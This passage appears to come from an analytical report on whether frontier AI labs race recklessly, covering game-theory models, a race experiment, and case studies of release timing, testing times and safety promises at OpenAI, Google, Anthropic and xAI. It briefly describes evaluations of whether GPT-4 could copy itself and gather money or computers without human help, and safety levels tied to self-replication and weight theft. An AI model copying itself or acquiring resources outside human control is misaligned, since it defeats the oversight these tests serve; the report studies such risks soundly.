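At an enmity of 0.2, a lab with a careful rival has no reason to cheat, because it gets 0.90 by being careful and only 0.80 by cheating. A lab that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too, so mutual care lasts only as long as each trusts the other. The incentive changes at an enmity of 0.4, where a lab with a careful rival gets 0.80 either way. Labs above that level need enforceable rules, while labs that mind losing less may only need a way to check on each other.

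The example's assumptions also favour the labs' usual excuse. Once one lab has taken the shortcut, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whatever the other does, so the other can truthfully say that cutting corners too adds no danger. But if each lab reasons this way about the other, both cut corners and create a risk that wouldn't exist if both had been careful. The payoffs also leave out everyone else, who would suffer from a disaster and may not care much which company wins.

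### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people recruited online play a longer game, in which each player ran a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

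The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, but risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. That risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The data didn't support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. People who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as people who faced 60 per cent. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

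In the fullest analysis, which covers 338 people, players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players with a lead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and is not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found all these patterns by exploring the data afterwards, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

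Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people would have been more careful without one. The rules also strongly rewarded a little recklessness. A player who chose Unsafe in one round out of nine would win the whole prize against a rival who always played Safe, at a risk of only 10 per cent even in the most dangerous group. The players gambled with their own earnings, whereas a lab also gambles with other people's safety. The experiment gives modest support to the narrow idea that people match a rival's carelessness. One could look for the same pattern among labs by checking what a company did just after a competitor shortened its safety tests.

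### What if the labs shared their findings?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much competition speeds labs up. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Slower progress leaves more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

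A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger, an amount Gan calls a hurdle. If one rule set the pace for every lab, no lab would gain on another, so the hurdle would be *r*, the monthly rate at which the industry discounts later profits. When *N* labs compete, the hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where π is the prize's share of the industry's final value and κ measures how much arriving early helps a lab win the prize.

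Each lab counts only its own share of the extra danger it causes, so the formula multiplies *r* by *N*. The rest of the formula is the benefit of taking the prize from rivals. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
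|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

If a single lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve. In the two-lab example, a careful lab that loses the race changes nothing, but here a lab that slows down makes the world safer even if its rivals carry on, so "somebody else would do it" is a poor defence against the charge of recklessness.

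If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, racing labs would put all the remaining 75 per cent into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent. A growing safety budget therefore does not prove that a lab has stopped racing.

The oddest result is that open source would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. Gan uses the term for an ideal arrangement where every lab immediately publishes whatever it learns about making models more capable. No lab could then get ahead, because speeding up its own research would also speed up everyone else's. Each lab would therefore have to take into account all the danger it adds instead of a third of it.

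Real labs would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI and leaves out misuse by criminals and hostile states. Anthropic did not share Mythos because attackers might use it.

Sharing findings makes AI develop far more slowly in Gan's model, so private ownership speeds up development there. A Marxist might still welcome the result, because publishing the findings takes them out of private ownership. Private ownership could also still limit the use of AI. Racing labs leave 45 per cent of their computing power for customers, while under the common rule customers would get about 95 per cent but wait longer for better models. The model has no prices or demand, so it can't establish that customers would be better off.

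It also isn't evidence that real labs are racing. Gan assumed that labs spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that behaviour. The 75 per cent danger at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the danger is 25 per cent instead, competition for the prize explains on average 44 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed behaviour. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates don't assume that development goes at full speed.

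### Does capitalism drive the race?

The rivalry is an assumption in these models. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Lovely (2024) blames it largely on capitalism. He argues that profit-maximising companies will keep imposing risks the rest of us never agreed to.

Lovely's argument doesn't require greedy executives. A developer at a leading lab told him that the labs' leaders expected AI to make money unnecessary and wanted profits mostly as a way to raise funds, but that investors then pressed for profits. The three leading labs all began as independent organisations with a mission, but by 2024 all depended on much larger companies. Lovely also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who doubts that good intentions matter much under such intense competition.

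Lovely put the point more sharply in *"Sam Altman Would Hate It"*, a 2026 post announcing his book *Obsolete*. He expects unregulated competitors to do "whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best". Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want. One can check his prediction by seeing whether labs try hard to make their models obey customers, because an unreliable product doesn't sell, but neglect dangers whose harm falls on others. Lovely's earlier article cited an estimate of only 400 full-time AI safety researchers in 2022, whereas a single AI conference had hosted nearly 30,000 researchers the year before. The figures are old, and they don't show how much of the neglect the market caused.

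Lovely also thinks that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, is "incredible", but that the wrong people are using it for the wrong things. So he holds a version of both diagnoses. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Jacobin's review of the book, likewise concludes that managing AI's dangers will require confronting the industry's concentrated power.

Capitalism can't be the whole explanation, though. Lovely himself mentions people who want the glory of creating a superhuman mind, and he treats rivalry between countries as a separate cause. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be government laboratories without changing the formulas. Private ownership can make losing worse, increase the number of competitors and give each of them a reason to keep secrets. To blame it for more than that, a critic would have to find other kinds of owners who took more care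 under the same rivalry.

### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, agrees that the labs are hurrying but doubts that AI is an arms race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a 2026 post on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she distinguishes between people who are racing and a situation that rewards them for it. She argues that chess champions aren't in a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers, however fiercely they play. She compares AI developers to cities that each drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

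Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. In that case, rushing can hurt even a selfish lab's own interests. Whether it does depends on how much safer a slower pace would make AI, and on whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

The two-lab example supports her claim. A lab with a careful rival gains from the shortcut only if the added chance of disaster is less than half the enmity, or under 30 per cent when enmity is 0.6. If the shortcut carried a 40 per cent risk, a lab would get 0.60 by taking it alone but 0.70 if both labs were careful, so they would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. They might still cut corners, since each would prefer to if it expected the other to. But their problem would then be distrust, which they could overcome by talking and letting each other inspect their work.

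If Grace is right, a lab that would do better by slowing down can't claim that competition leaves it no choice. But the labs may not see the danger as she does. A lab that puts the risk at 5 per cent has a selfish reason to race, and if it has misjudged the risk, its conduct may be better described as negligent than reckless.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also disputes that valuable technologies are unstoppable. She points out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, without needing an explicit agreement. These are good counterexamples, but no company was earning billions from human cloning when the restraint began.

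An executive's statement that competition forced a decision is weak evidence that it did, because AI companies can also benefit from talk of a race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the belief that another company will get there first makes AI's development look inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. It also argues that the promise of imminent human-level AI keeps attracting investment. The institute's 2025 doubts about the models' capabilities look less convincing now, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

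### What would each diagnosis predict?

Anyone who holds both diagnoses loosely can never be proved wrong, because releasing a model quickly counts as racing and withholding it counts as holding the technology back. Critics can avoid this only by stating beforehand what they expect to find and what would count against their view.

The strongest evidence of racing is that a lab takes less care when its rivals are close. A lab that tests its models for six weeks when it is well ahead, but for one week when a competitor is about to launch, behaves as Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race predicts. The charge of recklessness is much stronger if the lab's own staff had warned about the model it rushed out. A lab that is always hasty may be badly run rather than racing.

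When judging whether capitalism is holding AI back, it matters more whether another feasible owner, such as a public laboratory with the same chips and staff, would have withheld the same model.

Some findings would support both diagnoses, since a race that leaves safety research undone can itself be a fetter.

The table has a separate column for such findings. It also distinguishes development fettering from use fettering, but has no column for net fettering, which combines the two.

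| Evidence | Reckless racing predicts | Development fettering predicts | Use fettering predicts | Fits both diagnoses | Counts against racing | Counts against fettering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Labs bring launches forward and cut tests when a rival is close, despite known dangers | Secrecy and duplicated work make models improve more slowly than pooled research would | Labs keep finished, safe models unreleased for commercial reasons | Labs rush out models that are too unreliable for valuable work | Labs delay launches for safety while rivals overtake them | Other owners with similar resources build and release models no sooner |
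| Safety promises | Labs weaken promises once keeping them would cost ground to a rival | Labs neglect safety research they can't sell, and this later stalls progress | Labs cite safety to protect profitable exclusive access | Labs keep only the safeguards that help sales | Labs keep costly promises under pressure | Non-commercial developers do no more of the neglected research |
| Staff departures | Safety staff leave after managers override specific warnings to keep up | Researchers leave because managers drop promising work that has no product | Staff leave because the company blocks beneficial uses | Staff report that product work crowds out safety research | Leavers say that managers acted on their warnings | Researchers leave public institutions because labs let them achieve more |
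| Corporate restructuring | Labs loosen nonprofit control to fund the race, and safety oversight weakens | Investors steer research towards quick returns | Investors press for higher prices or narrower access | Investors gain power over both safety and access | Safety bodies keep their powers and use them to stop launches | New capital brings faster research and wider access |
| Capital spending | Labs match rivals' spending while safety work lags behind | Companies underinvest, or waste money by duplicating each other's projects | Chips sit idle, or train new models while customers wait | Labs take computing power from customers to keep up with rivals | Spending follows demand and ignores rivals' plans | No feasible owner would invest as much or use it better |
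| Restrictions on models | Labs lift restrictions when a rival launches, before safeguards are ready | Outside researchers can't study or build on the best models | Labs block safe and valuable uses to protect profits | Labs race to build models that they then can't safely share | Labs keep restrictions although they lose sales | Restrictions follow the danger, and any responsible owner would impose them |

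## Did rivalry bring releases forward and shorten safety testing?

If the racing diagnosis is right, labs should launch sooner and test less when a rival is close. Launch dates are public, so launch timing is fairly easy to check. Testing times are much harder to check because they come from the labs themselves or from staff who spoke to reporters anonymously, and because people mean different things by "testing".

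### A chatbot that waited and one that didn't

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before any rival had a popular chatbot. The company wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it chose to use the model for safety research rather than release it, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap with the best publicly available AI had narrowed. In February 2026 Amodei told a podcast that he had worried about starting an arms race and that waiting was "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

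Both accounts are Anthropic's own, and Amodei gave his after years of competing with OpenAI. The 2023 account is more useful because it includes a condition. Anthropic was willing to hold back a model that would have advanced the frontier, but not one that roughly matched it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the release of language models as a case study in costly signals, which are statements or actions that would harm the sender if it went back on them. Giving up a year of sales is better evidence of caution than a speech, but Anthropic didn't publish its explanation for doing so until March 2023, too late to reassure anyone at OpenAI.

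In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. The company had been preparing GPT-4 for early 2023, but top executives changed the plan, according to *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023). Some feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. They also thought that feedback on an older model would help improve the new one. Roose relied on anonymous current and former employees, and OpenAI declined to comment.

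So rivalry did bring this launch forward, even though no rival had moved yet. At least one company had a chatbot it could have released but had decided to wait. The launch is harder to call reckless, because ChatGPT ran on an improved version of a model from 2020 and some employees expected the public to find it boring.

### Google reverses itself

Google comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it faced much the same decision with and without a close rival. In 2020 it announced a chatbot, Meena, but judged it too risky to release, according to three people cited in The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In December 2022, after ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Google opened a new chatbot, Bard, to some users on 21 March 2023.

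Two of Google's reviewers recommended blocking Bard. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Jen Gennai, who ran Google's responsible innovation group, removed that recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes an employee who asked Bard how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have caused a crash. Nearly 7,000 people saw an internal note asking the company not to launch. Gennai had already told her group that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for fairness, where reviewers had been aiming for 99, but that products would still need a perfect score for child safety.

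Gennai replied that reviewers of an experiment weren't supposed to decide whether it went ahead. She said she had added risks to their list and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers.

The two newspapers drew on internal documents and on 15 and 18 current and former employees, so the evidence is unusually close to events. However, staff who lost the argument probably had more reason to talk than those who won it. The arrival of a competitor best explains Google's change of mind, although the technology had also improved since 2020 and a limited experiment is less risky than a full launch. Google's managers knew about Bard's faults, but it is less clear that the danger was serious enough to make the launch reckless, since some employees thought Bard was safer than the chatbots people were already using.

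Microsoft is a weaker example of rivalry hastening a release than it first appears. It unveiled a chatbot in its Bing search engine about six weeks before Bard came out, although ethicists and other employees had warned the previous year that such a product could spread disinformation. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later, but he sent it in March 2023, after the Bing launch. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had started pushing every product team to adopt AI in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The company said that six years of work on responsible AI had allowed it to move quickly and thoughtfully.

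### Six months for GPT-4, a week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a week before Google released Bard. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions, partly because it worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad habits and make powerful AI arrive sooner. OpenAI had planned an early 2023 launch before it thought of releasing ChatGPT, so competition doesn't seem to have changed GPT-4's release date much.

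OpenAI also tried to measure acceleration risk. It recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked how changing the timing, publicity or commercial terms of the launch would affect concrete signs of a race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not wait another six months, and it noted that quiet launches have limited effect when people can easily try a striking new ability themselves, which was roughly the case with ChatGPT.

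Companies rarely publish evidence that their own launch will make their industry more dangerous, as OpenAI did here. But OpenAI called the method experimental and didn't report how large an effect the forecasters expected. Launching was a reasonable choice if the extra six months would have slowed the race only slightly, but if the effect was large, OpenAI knowingly gave up a real safety benefit. The forecasts do undercut the excuse that one lab's restraint changes nothing, since the forecasters expected OpenAI's to make a difference.

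Even GPT-4's six months of testing left gaps. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire money or computers without human help. The group had access only to early versions and couldn't train them further to bring out hidden abilities. It did not test the version OpenAI launched, which had improvements relevant to that test.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week before launching it on 13 May 2024. A July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, cited three people who said that safety staff felt pressure to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Those sources didn't blame a particular rival, though OpenAI unveiled the model one day before Google's annual developer conference.

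A member of the testing team, also anonymous, said a week had been enough to complete the tests. He said staff had rehearsed them beforehand and leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, tested version if anything alarming turned up. But he admitted the schedule was "squeezed" and said the team had since decided not to work that way again. An OpenAI spokesperson denied cutting corners and said the company had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

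The week was also only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and ending about six weeks after it.

So OpenAI set the release date first and scheduled the most important tests to fit it. Staff expected the model to pass, though, and there was a fallback. This looks more like bad management than a deliberate decision to risk serious harm, but it is also how a company would behave if it thought delay was expensive.

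### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3

In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff told Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. At the time, Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. The account appears in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025), a Bloomberg Businessweek profile for which Amodei gave interviews.

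Amodei's staff offered to work through the night and finish the extra tests in 72 hours. He says he refused because they would do a bad job. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late. Amodei called the delay "painful" given the competition.

This is evidence against the claim that labs are racing recklessly, because Anthropic slowed down when rivals were close and its staff had raised a specific warning. But the delay was only a few days, and the best details come from Amodei himself. We also can't tell from this episode what Anthropic would have done if the tests had gone badly and the repairs had taken six months.

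But two months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, a story picked up by Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight staff members and outside testers had described the change, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). One current tester called the new schedule "reckless", in a quotation repeated by City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

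The model was o3, which OpenAI designed to reason through problems before answering. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They also said that OpenAI had run some specialised misuse tests only on older models. In these tests, staff train a model further on dangerous material to see how much it could help a determined attacker. A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of its models.

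OpenAI answered that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the ones it released, and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Newspapers compared the few days of testing for o3 with the six months for GPT-4. That exaggerates the change, because the six months included research and fixes, while the few days were the time some testers had with a model. The testers' own comparison with earlier schedules is fairer, and it still suggests a large cut in testing time.

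### Safety reports that came late

A lab can test a model properly without publishing enough for outsiders to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Transformer pointed out that Google had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports for significant new models. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report would follow.

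Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card (2025) on 16 April. An AI governance expert called it "meager" in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google's stated policy was to publish a detailed technical report only after a model family became generally available, and it still called this model a preview. That is a poor excuse, since the public could already use the model. OpenAI (2025) published a system card for GPT-4.5 on the day it released that model as a "research preview". When British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust, the company told Fortune (2025) that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

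OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model.

In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. The company has since become more thorough. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking and manipulation.

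Late reports are weak evidence of racing. A hurried lab would neglect paperwork that brings in no customers, but so would a secretive or badly organised one. Anthropic faces the same competitive pressure and, according to Fortune (2025), has always published its model cards at launch.

### How much faster are releases?

In late 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1. Google had just released Gemini 3 Pro, and Altman had declared OpenAI's own "code red". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped the release but hadn't determined its date, according to Fortune (2025). Selected customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI had evidently finished the model before the code red. OpenAI could still have rushed the last steps, but nobody has shown that it did.

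The table shows the gaps between OpenAI's main numbered GPT models. For other labs, it shows a gap only where no major model came in between. A dash means the figure is unknown or the gap would be misleading.

| Model | Launch | Gap since previous model | Known testing or waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | – | 13 days from order to launch |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 months | Six months of safety work |
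| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 months | One week for catastrophic risks; outside tests from March to June |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 9 months | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | Days for some testers |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 months | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 3 months | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Under 1 month | Several weeks with selected customers |
| First Claude | Early 2023 | – | About a year between training and release |
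| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | Almost a week added |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3 months | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 8 months | – |

The gaps between OpenAI's releases have shrunk partly because of how it numbers its products. The table leaves out GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 as minor revisions, but GPT-5.1, which it includes, may not have been a much bigger step. Whole generations are a better measure. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and less than 16 months from GPT-5 to the GPT-6 series. The programmer Simon Willison describes GPT-6.1 Terra, from that series, as the successor to GPT-5.6 Terra.

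Release dates in 2026 are weaker evidence of competition because the American government began to influence them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol just 17 days after Fable 5, for example, but only to government-approved customers. Anthropic's April safety report on Mythos Preview was 244 pages long, according to *The Deferral Trap*, so the late reports of 2025 weren't the start of a steady decline across the industry.

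### Is a shorter test a worse test?

Shorter testing needn't be less thorough. A team that has tested five models has its questions, software and experts ready for the sixth, and the staff who rehearsed GPT-4o's tests were using this advantage. Automation can also save time. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to Fortune (2026). That figure covers research in general, but it makes it quite believable that machines can do a good deal of testing.

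The Financial Times' sources alleged that OpenAI ran its specialised misuse tests only on older models. If that is true, automation can't explain why newer models didn't get those tests. The testers who complained also knew about the automated tools and still wanted more time.

Labs can fairly say that a small update needs less testing than a new generation. OpenAI found no significant increase in risk from GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, compared with its existing models, but it had to test the model to learn this. Frequent updates can also add up quickly. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for GPT-5, released four months earlier.

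More capable models need harder tests. A model that can break into operating systems needs weeks of examination by hackers, unlike one that can barely write a working exploit. Equal testing times in 2023 and 2026 would therefore arguably mean that labs had become less careful. So the best evidence against OpenAI is the testers' judgment that they had too little time to do the job properly, which matters more than the number of days they had.

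### The case for releasing gradually

The labs also argue for releasing early because millions of users will find faults that a hundred testers miss, and it is better to find them in a weak model than in a powerful one. They say that releasing models in small steps also gives schools, employers and governments time to adjust. OpenAI described GPT-4's launch as a balance between limiting risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment. Some Google employees likewise wanted to release new technology as soon as possible so that public feedback could improve it.

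Releasing ChatGPT gave OpenAI data for improving GPT-4 that it could not have gathered in the same way in the laboratory. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them to make GPT-4 more accurate. It also used real requests, with users' consent, to teach GPT-4 what to refuse. GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests.

The argument works best when mistakes are small and reversible. A false answer about history does limited harm, and the lab can correct the model the following week. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the lab learns about the fault too late. Schillace's email about fixing things later applies reasoning from ordinary software that may not hold for AI.

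OpenAI's own forecasters identified another drawback of gradual release. A lab learns from each launch, but the launch also gives rivals a reason to hurry. ChatGPT gave OpenAI valuable feedback, but within weeks it also led Google to declare a code red. A lab could get some of the benefit while putting less pressure on rivals by releasing to a limited group or launching with little publicity. The argument for gradual release doesn't justify less testing before each small step.

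### Why did some releases wait?

Anyone who thinks the labs are racing has to explain Meena, the first Claude, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The long delays are easier to reconcile with racing than they may seem. Google held back Meena and Anthropic held back Claude before any competitor had a popular chatbot, and both companies released one after ChatGPT had changed the market. OpenAI also did most of its work on GPT-4 before that change. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a lab can take more precautions when rivals are less of a threat.

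Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all fallen behind schedule with their largest models by spring 2025. The models may have been harder to build than the companies expected, so these delays aren't evidence of restraint.

A careful lab can sometimes avoid delay by preparing safeguards early. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, as a precaution, and said that starting early had given it time to develop and test them. This supports Anthropic's claim that safety and competition can go together. But preparing early only works while safety research keeps up, and OpenAI's training pause of August 2026 suggests that it isn't always enough.

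### Does haste hold AI back?

These launches seem to show capitalism speeding up AI development rather than holding it back. Roose reported that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months, and the labs have improved their models very quickly since. Competition also seems to have removed an obstacle at Google. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers had trouble getting access to the company's most advanced models and often experimented with other companies' instead.

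A Marxist could correctly reply that Google, a private company, had kept the technology idle, but it did so partly out of caution about ethics. A public laboratory that took its reviewers' warnings seriously would probably have held Meena back too.

The claim that haste misdirects work is more promising. One former Google employee said that managers discouraged research on fairness in machine learning because it got in the way of "real work". In January 2022, Google wouldn't let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper on privacy and security weaknesses in large models, so he released it through the École Polytechnique in France, where he was a professor. This happened ten months before ChatGPT came out, so the race didn't cause it. It is a small example of a company holding back useful knowledge that a university was willing to share.

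Anthropic also holds back knowledge, for almost the opposite reason. It wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field. Someone who wants AI to advance faster can call that development fettering. But the policy also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, so it is hard to say how much of the policy comes from private ownership and how much from fear of the technology.

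OpenAI's code red of late 2025 is the clearest example of rivalry redirecting work. Altman delayed several other projects to put more staff and computing power into improving ChatGPT. Simo defended this as a way of setting priorities, which any organisation with limited staff has to do. To argue that capitalism held AI back here, a critic would have to show that the delayed projects were worth more to the public than a better ChatGPT.

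## Did labs keep their promises to slow down or stop?

Labs' promises are easier to interpret than their release dates, because a company can launch a model quickly for many reasons. If a lab says in advance that it will stop under certain conditions, then drops the promise because stopping would let rivals get ahead, competition is the likely cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both made promises like this when having to stop still seemed a long way off.

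### OpenAI's offer to step aside

OpenAI made the more generous promise in its 2018 Charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI worried that late AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause as one way it had tried to give itself the right incentives.

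Proving that OpenAI broke this promise is hard because OpenAI alone decided which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were to AGI. Anthropic was the obvious candidate for such a rival. Its founders had left OpenAI over safety, and by April 2026 it was worth about as much as OpenAI, according to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic, but it could argue that Anthropic was still more than two years from AGI, or that the two companies have different values.

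That same month, Altman published new principles for OpenAI, and Desmarais noticed that they contained nothing about stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This predicts a joint pause but commits OpenAI to much less than the Charter did. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he didn't explain why the clause about stepping aside had gone. His fear that a few companies will control superintelligence may partly explain it, since helping one rival to win would make that more likely.

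### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made a more exact promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but can't yet cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ASL-3 model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs that it can copy itself without help. Each level required certain safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it couldn't provide them.

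Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model was still roughly a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real danger. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training while it studied the risk. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

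In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it would lead to a "race to the bottom". It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government initiative, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

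Some of the smaller terms would also have cost money. With ASL-3 models, Anthropic or its customers would keep records of requests and answers for at least 30 days, in case of an emergency. This conflicts with the zero data retention that some businesses want, where their supplier keeps no such records. Anthropic said it would explore exceptions for low-risk uses.

Anthropic changed other terms shortly before they would have applied. It had promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, but it dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. In May, it also decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons: dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and few employees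 would be capable of the theft. Those arguments are reasonable, but the timing of the changes is also consistent with commercial pressure.

### What if a rival goes first?

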